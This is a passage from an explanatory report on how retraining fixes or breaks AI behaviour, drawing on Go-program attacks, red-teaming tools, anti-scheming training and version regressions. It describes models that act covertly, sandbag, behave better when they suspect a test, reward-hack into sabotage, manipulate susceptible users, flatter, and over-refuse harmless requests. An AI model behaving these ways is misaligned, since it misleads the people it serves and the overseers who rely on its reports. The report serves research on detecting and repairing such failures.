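The table shows the percentage of games that the opponents won, with the defending program's visits in brackets.

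| Defence | Earlier opponents | Newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 | 95.7 (4,096) |
| KataGo retrained to May 2023 | 0 (32) | 47 (4,096); 17.5 (100,000) |
| KataGo retrained to December 2023 | 0 | 65 (4,096); 91 with a different attack (512) |
| KataGo retrained to May 2024 | 0 | 56 (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Low single digits | 81 (512) and 4 (4,096) for one opponent; 42 (65,536) for another |
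| Vision transformer | 2.5 (512) | 78 (65,536) |

All the retrained programs played well against opponents they had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo could still beat the opponents from every earlier round, so the new repairs hadn't undone the old ones. But each defence failed against new opponents. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, keeps that conclusion. Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring but changed its size, its position or the arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations about equally easy to handle.

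Retraining did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The opponent that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, even after training that would have taken one graphics processor about 1,400 days. By contrast, the original ring opponent had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at higher levels of search. The nine-round defence also needed a lot of computing power, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

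A later design produced better results on recorded games. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network and tested the result on 24 games from the original ring opponent. Their measure of the attack's chance of success was 23.91 percent, compared with 70.44 percent for a conventional network. The test resembles those in the "earlier opponents" column because the opponent had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the new design.

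### Why the Go repairs stayed narrow

KataGo's developer gave a convincing explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments. Ring positions vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, the space inside it, the strength of its connections and the condition of the surrounding groups, and these combine into a huge number of situations. KataGo learns to handle similar complexity in ordinary fights because they are common in its own games. Rings are rare in those games, and what the program learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. An opponent needs only one or two of the remaining weaknesses, and after it has found them, finding more would gain it little.

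This resembles the scattered system in the theoretical example, where each repair removes one rare failure type among many. Tseng and colleagues' results can't show how many types there are, but nine rounds of repair were clearly too few.

Retraining was slow to correct KataGo's play even against a single attack. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer, writing as lightvector, reported that a retrained version had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture of the ring. It had improved less in earlier positions, where it could still avoid trouble. He expected successive versions to improve in progressively earlier positions.

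The different attack in the table, which beat the December 2023 version 91 percent of the time, exploited another kind of mistake. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stopped it from recapturing. According to the developer, this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and similar arrangements of stones are usually harmless. The car-wash question also depends on a detail that rarely matters.

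Each opponent had trained for a long time to find positions that KataGo mishandled, and ordinary human players would rarely produce those positions by accident. The win rates are therefore evidence about how many related weaknesses a repair left behind, but they give little indication of how often unseen failures would occur in normal play.

A much smaller experiment outside Go followed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After retraining, successful attacks on its main weak point fell 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of the successful attacks.

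Repeated attack and repair has produced more encouraging results with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model searched for attacks while others learned to resist them. Attacking several models at once produced more varied attacks. The defending models were tested on held-out cases of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that a model processes. Their scores rose fairly steadily during training, so the repairs worked on at least some cases outside the training set. Held-out scores are weaker evidence than games against a new opponent, however, because the retrained Go programs had also looked almost fully repaired on the equivalent test.

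### Training on mistakes found by a search

Most failures of language models don't involve an attacker, and developers can search for these ordinary mistakes too. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which one language model writes questions to expose another model's mistakes. It uses tools such as web search and code to establish the correct answers. Some questions explore new topics, while others vary a question that has already led to mistakes.

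The program has to divide its effort between known weaknesses and unexplored topics. Each question $v$ descends from an earlier question $u$, and the program chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the number of times the program has built on question $v$, $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those attempts that exposed a mistake, and $N(u)$ is the same count for $u$. A larger $\beta$ favours exploration. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $N(u)$ is 12. A question that exposed mistakes in four of ten attempts scores 0.90, while one that exposed none in two attempts scores 1.11. The program therefore tries the second question again.

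Twelve models, tested with five sets of starting questions, answered between 31 and 90 percent of the generated questions incorrectly. Failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower, because the program is designed to find questions that models get wrong. The search also found more varied mistakes than the existing tests did. Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes fell into four groups on those tests and nineteen smaller groups in the search.

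Huang and colleagues then trained two models on the mistakes. The models' scores on difficult questions improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples. With more examples, the gains shrank and scores sometimes dropped slightly. The researchers suggest that the larger sets contained many similar mistakes, which taught the models narrow patterns. Scores on held-out questions from the original tests stayed about the same.

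A few hundred examples can therefore repair some weaknesses without obvious damage elsewhere. But Huang and colleagues report the scores by subject collection, so the results don't show whether training on one group of mistakes also corrected another. Testing that would require withholding an entire group of mistakes from training.

For the five models with published figures, the grouping program classed between 32 and 51 percent of the mistakes as noise, meaning they fit no group. Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate as a sign of good results. Some of these mistakes may come from faulty questions, but others could be failures that resemble few others, as would be expected if the distribution of failures had a heavy tail. Training on the largest groups would probably leave many of these rare failures uncorrected.

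Huang and colleagues also compared successive generations of Mistral and GPT models. The newer models' mistakes formed fewer, tighter groups, often in specialised areas of science, although some weaknesses persisted across versions. The pattern is consistent with developers fixing common failures first, but the models differed in many other ways.

### Automated repairs for ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner released in August 2026, tests repairs on a wider range of new cases. In this work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for ten known failures, including agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, revealing private information and making claims that a source doesn't support. *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), describes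 an earlier system that automated repairs for a shorter list of failures.

Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five tests. It then revised the method and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For a test with a maximum score of 1, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

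A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore counts as 75 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the $k$-th root of the product of $k$ shares. If a method achieved 80 percent on two tests and nothing on a third, its ordinary average would be 53 percent, but its geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed while neglecting one version of the failure.

The agents never saw a further test for each failure. How far it differed from the others varied:

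| Failure | Tests used to improve the method | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | Text adventure games and a second test | Other games from the same collection |
| Revealing private information | Several sets of privacy cases | Cases under a European regulation that the other tests left out |
| Agreeing with false beliefs | Questions, feedback and personal disputes | Longer conversations in which a user pushes back |
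| Social bias | Reference letters and biographies | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Obeying planted instructions | Attacks in text | Attacks on a model that uses tools |

For all ten failures, the model repaired with the method that scored best on the visible tests also beat the original model on the held-out test. If the repairs had no effect outside the visible tests, ten wins out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the repairs generalised, but counting wins doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

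Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a system in which one language model generates scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour from another. They tested conversations of one, three and five turns, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. The training methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers still had to specify which failure Petri should look for.

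Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. These figures need care because the agents were trying to raise scores on the same tests, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also selected the agents' best score from roughly 150 attempts, so it may be high partly by chance. The repairs also lowered scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases.

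In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's Petri alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. But here Sonnet 5 used Petri to choose among more than 50 solutions, so the score is not an independent test of generalisation.

The study now has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no test to improve against when a failure is unknown or too rare to have its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related concern that automated research on tasks whose results people can't easily judge could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers could then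 become confident in a repair that hadn't worked.

### Models that may recognise a test

A held-out test is less useful if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They were concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. As a measurable proxy, they used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an assessment.

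"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to consider written principles against deception before acting. The models were then tested on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, chosen to differ substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. These reductions, by a factor of about 30, are among the best evidence that a correction can work well beyond its training examples, although further searching still found rare serious failures.

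However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the evaluations. Suppose a model recognised 80 percent of its tests and behaved perfectly in those. An average rate of 0.4 percent would then mean a rate of 2 percent, five times as high, in situations it took to be real. The repair would still be valuable, but the headline result would overstate its effect.

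Tests can also miss a failure simply because none of them target it. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. The company added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, only after the incidents.

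### Chat training that did not reach agent tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), another Anthropic study, found a sharp boundary between the situations a repair covered and those it missed. It examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and also developed wider problems, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

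The researchers then applied safety training based on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those chats, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks, where the model worked through several steps and used tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Both sets of tests concerned the same model and the same broad problem, so the difference in setting probably explains the difference in results. It also makes the large reduction in the anti-scheming result less surprising, since that training dealt directly with how a model should act on a task. The researchers extended the repair to agent tasks by making the safety training more varied. They also succeeded by preventing the cheating, and by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that context, which stopped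 it from learning the broader bad behaviour.

### Training against failures nobody has listed

All of these repairs began with a known failure. Latent adversarial training is meant to work without one. It disturbs a model's internal calculations instead of searching for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

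A neural network processes an input in layers. If $f$ represents the earlier layers and $g$ the later ones, the training can be written as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, the inner step searches for a change $\delta$ to the internal state, no larger than a small limit $\epsilon$, that maximizes the loss $L$, a measure of error. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the right output despite this change. Ordinary adversarial training makes a similar change to the input instead.

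Many different inputs might produce a similar internal state, so a model that learns to handle that state could become more reliable on all of them, including inputs nobody has tried. But some changes to the internal state may not correspond to any real input, and a real failure may fall outside the limit the developer chose.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. The tests included kinds of attack that they had kept out of training, and hidden triggers planted in a model to cause bad behaviour. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method usually improved both resistance to the new attacks and performance on normal inputs.

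Later tests gave mixed results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) tested a version of the method that steers the changes made inside the model towards a particular unwanted behaviour. This made models more resistant to attempts to obtain forbidden help and removed planted behaviour without the researchers knowing the trigger. The developer no longer had to list the inputs that cause a failure, but still had to specify the kind of output to prevent.

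*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found a limit similar to the one in the Go results. A model trained with latent adversarial training resisted interference based on other models' internal patterns better than comparison models did, but it was more vulnerable to interference based on its own. Tseng and colleagues had suggested the method as a faster way to find varied attacks on Go programs, but faster training wouldn't remove the need to test against an attacker that can adapt.

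### When a fix reached new cases

The clearest difference between broad and narrow repairs is the variety of situations in training. When Chen and colleagues' agents improved a method against only one test, the repair didn't generalise. Using several tests of the same failure worked better, and varied safety training worked on agent tasks where training on chat prompts had not. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments also support varied training, since using random names for the moves taught a model to follow new names. The advice to vary training has a limit in Go, where nine successive opponents provided some variety but far less than the range of possible ring positions.

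It also seems to matter whether the model can already do the right thing. About 74 percent of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study drew on answers from the model they were repairing, and none could copy a stronger one. So the model could often already produce the better behaviour, and training made it more consistent. The same is probably true of a model that can follow a rule openly but sometimes breaks it in secret. KataGo, by contrast, hadn't developed the skill to work out which rings would survive. Correcting a general habit can improve behaviour in thousands of situations at once, while a missing skill may need practice in many of them. No study compared the two directly, so this is an inference.

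The choice of test also explains some of the contrast. If the Go researchers had tested only earlier opponents, they would have reported an almost complete repair. Most of the language-model studies used questions or scenarios that didn't adapt to the finished model the way the later Go opponents did, and some of those repairs might do much worse against an attacker with months to prepare. Varied held-out cases are a more relevant test for a developer worried about ordinary users, who don't search for weaknesses. But researchers choose those cases because they expect them to be difficult or informative, so the developer can't use a lower failure rate on them to estimate the failure rate on unseen cases without knowing how often similar cases occur in use.

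## What retraining breaks: experiments and comparisons between versions

Retraining can improve or worsen a model's behavior on cases outside the training set. For example, a correction to the car-wash question can go too far.

### Why a fix for one case alters others

All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so a developer can't adjust the answer to one prompt in isolation. For a single small training step, calculus gives an estimate of the side effect. If the step reduces the error $L_a$ on a collected case $a$, the error $L_b$ on another case $b$ changes by about

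$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_a\cdot\nabla L_b$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, and the dot means multiplying the two cases' gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If both cases need similar changes to the weights, the product is positive and the fix also improves case $b$. If they need opposite changes, the product is negative and case $b$ gets worse. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for the car-wash question is (3, 1). A case with the gradient (2, −1) improves, because the product is 5, while a case with the gradient (−1, 2) gets slightly worse, because the product is −1.

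A real model has billions of weights and can receive an unlimited range of prompts, so nobody can calculate the product for every case. The developer steers the change by choosing examples, and the model often learns more from them than the developer intended.

### Accidental lessons from separate datasets

When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces such failures to how developers assemble training data. Each dataset, or chunk, teaches one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. The examples in a chunk may also share accidental features, such as a turn of phrase, and the model can learn to treat these as cues for the behaviour.

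One clear example comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data. The data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users instead of agreeing with everything. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers reject the claim. This training was meant to stop the model from going along with false claims, but it also led the model to deny the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

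Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of these examples. Removing some of the false inventions, or adding questions about true ones with proper answers, made the models less likely to deny true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims, so the correction didn't have to cause the damage. The added questions work like the "hard negatives" in Pioneer Agent's repairs, since they teach the model when not to apply the new behaviour.

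To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF, which needs no access to a model's weights or training data. The user describes a kind of bad behaviour, such as contradicting somebody who is right. SURF picks up to five prompt features, for example a scientific topic and a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and a language model writes a prompt that has them. The target model answers, and a judge model scores the violation from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ a weight:

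$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of features, and the last factor is 1 if the set includes $a$ and 0 otherwise. A feature that appears in prompts scoring 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, so SURF is three times as likely to draw it in the next round as a feature that appears in only one prompt, scoring 80. A typical search generates 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, and 15 searches run in parallel.

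The researchers ran SURF on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 mini and Tülu 3, and examined 75 prompts for each model and behaviour. Among the commercial models, the share of prompts that drew an unwarranted contradiction ranged from 9 percent for Opus to 52 percent for Haiku. The share that drew a refusal of a harmless request was 100 percent for four of the models and 1 percent for Opus. These are the worst prompts the search could find, so the percentages don't measure how often users run into the problem. But the failures weren't flukes, because the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled 100 answers to each version.

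A second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data, so the researchers could use it only on Tülu 3. A language model first writes ten short phrases describing each training prompt and ten describing each answer. TURF then selects the phrase that best describes what is wrong with the bad answer, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts how often each feature appears in the matching prompts. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a request used formal language. For this failure, the training prompt used highly formal vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

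Such counts establish only a correlation, whereas in the experiments on inventions, researchers changed the data and observed the effect. Reinforcement learning strengthened some of the accidental associations and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which. Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but didn't eliminate them. SURF needs somebody to describe the behaviour to look for, and the study covered only single exchanges, not long conversations.

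### How far a model moves, and how much it forgets

Retraining can make a model forget existing abilities, even when the examples are well chosen. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. This loss can also impair the new skill, for example when a user wants a maths problem solved in lowercase letters only. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified model of classification to give one possible reason for forgetting. If correct demonstrations all share a style, learning that style can shift the boundary between the model's old answers.

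Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. They trained dozens of versions of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on maths, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same score on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their old ability, even though their training did not penalise moving away from the starting model.

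To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far each model had moved on the new task:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task, $\pi_0$ is the old model and $\pi$ is the new one. This measure averages over the old model's answers, whereas the penalty in Meta's training averages over the new model's. The measure therefore becomes large when the new model has almost stopped giving an answer that the old one gave often.

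Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. A developer could reward either one, or show the model demonstrations that always give the second.

| Answer | Old model | After rewarding either correct answer | After demonstrations of the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| Second correct answer | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Distance $D$ | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

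Both new models are right 99 percent of the time, but training on demonstrations moved the model more than six times as far from the original as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to reach a solution close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, it converges to the closest one.

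The distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 percent in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 percent in the small network. When the researchers trained that network on demonstrations chosen to keep the distance as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning can preserve old abilities, provided the example answers are close to the model's own.

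Later work has weakened both the comparison and the explanation. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from aggressive settings. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's old abilities. The estimate for a single small step can't explain this, because under that estimate halving $\eta$ would halve both the benefit and the damage. Joshi and colleagues don't offer an explanation, but one possibility is that gentler training ends closer to the old model, which would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' measure of distance.

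Training on a model's own answers may still help with some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with a method in which the model writes its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. After careful tuning, the two did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of old ability, while the other method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that the starting model also matters. In simple simulations, supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning when the old model favoured a single kind of answer, but reinforcement learning forgot less when it favoured several.

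Forgetting under reinforcement learning also increases when a developer trains a model on one task after another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in succession. They compared its average score immediately after learning each task with its average on all five at the end. The average fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent with supervised fine-tuning, and from 59.3 to 48.5 percent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

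Luo and colleagues argue that how far a model moves on old tasks is what matters. A penalty measured on the current task protects earlier behaviour only if the old and current prompts are similar. When they added such a penalty to GRPO, models of all three sizes they tested learned new tasks less well, and their final scores did not consistently improve. Their alternative identifies the weights that changed most during each task and discourages later training from changing them again. With this method, the average fell only from 69.7 to 67.3 percent.

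The link between distance and forgetting is also less regular than it appears in the original figures. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the expected relationship on one dataset, but on another, models that had moved further often forgot less. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only six results for each combination of model and task. Distance on the new task looks like a useful warning sign, but a developer can't rely on it to rule out damage elsewhere.

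Retraining can also make models less safe. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. The more this fine-tuning changed the models, the lower they scored on both safety and helpfulness, although the maths problems had nothing to do with either.

### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

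Training a model to behave badly in one area can also make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes recommended harmful actions or stated that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

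In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, but the wider change in the model's behavior didn't appear. That change apparently depended on the implied deception as well as the code. In another version, the researchers included a trigger phrase with the insecure examples, and the model misbehaved mainly when the phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

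Reversing the change can be easy. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But such a repair may not work in every setting. Anthropic found that safety training on chat prompts left its cheating model misaligned in agent tasks.

### Approval from a susceptible few

A model trained on user feedback can learn to treat some people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while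 behaving properly with everybody else.

A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations from such a system has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Complaints would also be a poor guide, because the users harmed by the failure approve of it. Cursor's argument that real users expose reward gaming by objecting to it therefore doesn't apply here.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Because the users were simulated by language models, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would respond the same way. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which is a concrete example of the general risk of training on approval.

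### Comparing one release with the next

Suppose a developer retrains a model on errands that need a car and compares the old and new versions on 1,000 test questions:

| Questions | Number | Old version right | New version right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands that need the car | 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Errands that don't | 100 | 95 | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else | 800 | 720 | 724 | 24 | 20 |
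| Total | 1,000 | 825 | 889 | 104 | 40 |

The score rises from 82.5 to 88.9 percent, but the new version fails 40 questions that the old one answered correctly. The score on everything else hardly changes, although 44 of those answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Researchers call the 40 failures negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of test cases, which gives 4 percent here. Dividing by the 825 questions that the old version got right, as some later studies do, gives 4.8 percent.

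The best-known comparison of commercial releases shows that a change of format can easily look like a loss of ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou initially reported that between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent and the share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent.

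The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was testing for primes. The code failed because the June version had added formatting marks around it, and the original study hadn't checked whether the code solved the problem. The objection is right about ability, but the change was still a regression for a customer whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, because it would have broken the customer's product.

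Studies that compare individual answers still find many regressions. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in language classifiers even after very slight changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flip rates above 60 percent for some updates and tasks, with more flips when the overall improvement was small. Its counts for summarising dialogue were especially high because they came from a continuous score, which picks up small changes in wording.

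Sheng and Lu (2026) examined updates to downloadable models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In each of five updates within a model family, the new version failed between 10 and 17 programming problems from the HumanEval test that the old one had solved. The old versions had each solved at most 125 of the problems counted, so every update broke at least 8 percent of the problems the old version had solved. When asked about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, while Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

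The old model's uncertainty only partly explained which answers flipped. But Sheng and Lu compared only one answer per problem from each version, so some flips may involve problems that either model gets right only some of the time. The newer versions may also differ in pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

On multiple-choice tests, luck produces flips as well. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. If questions have $k$ options and the two versions score $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

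$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

The fraction is an estimate of how many of the old version's correct answers were lucky guesses. If each question has four options and both versions score 80 percent, about 1.3 percent of the questions would flip from right to wrong even if the model had forgotten nothing.

After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance on maths and logic often improved. The losses were much smaller than the 33-point average in the fine-tuning experiment, probably because established developers mix many kinds of data and tune their training more carefully.

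### Replay, staged release and regression tests

Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, so an update that damages old behaviour also raises the training error. A developer who no longer has the original data can use similar examples. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined such substitutes with a weak penalty for moving away from the old model, which cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average without reducing what the models learned. A penalty ten times as strong practically eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced new learning. These results cover only the abilities the researchers measured, and replay does not directly protect rare cases missing from the replayed examples.

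In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then extends it to more people. This limits the harm, but it also gives the developer fewer chances to notice a rare failure. Suppose a product has 10 million uses a day and an update breaks one use in 100,000. If the developer releases the update to 1 percent of traffic, the failure will occur about once a day, compared with 100 times a day after a full release, and someone still has to recognise it as a regression.

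A developer who keeps the old version running can use software to send only the riskiest requests back to it, rather than returning all users. Sheng and Lu tested this approach. The new model's confidence was the best guide to risk on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how much the two versions differed helped more often with harder maths and code. No single signal worked best for every update. Running both versions also costs more than running one.

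A regression test is a stored prompt with a check on the answer, which every new version has to pass. Developers can add a test for each failure they fix, so that they notice if a later update brings it back. A fairly small set of tests may be enough to detect broad forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that most old abilities declined together, and that they chose the same training settings using three benchmarks as they did using all nine.

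Narrow damage is much easier to miss. A test set drawn at random from past use will probably leave out a rare case, just as a random sample of training data does. Even a test on the right subject can miss the damage because of how its questions are worded. In Murray and colleagues' trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" all 20 times, but never to "Can 2+5=7?" Similarly, Tülu 3 would have passed a test set full of false inventions. Catching its mistake about the lightning rod required asking about a true one.

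## Case reports from ChatGPT: flattery, users in distress and long-running agents

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests, but it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Retraining had caused this failure. In two later cases, OpenAI found failures while its models were in use and used retraining as part of the fix.

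### An update that users liked too much

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. OpenAI wrote that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins only when

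$$(1-w)\times 1.0 + w\times 0.5 \;>\; (1-w)\times 0.8 + w\times 0.9, \quad\text{that is, } w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Two changes that each shifted 0.2 of the weight towards user approval would pass if tested separately. Together they would bring $w$ to 0.4, and training would start to favour the flattering answer.

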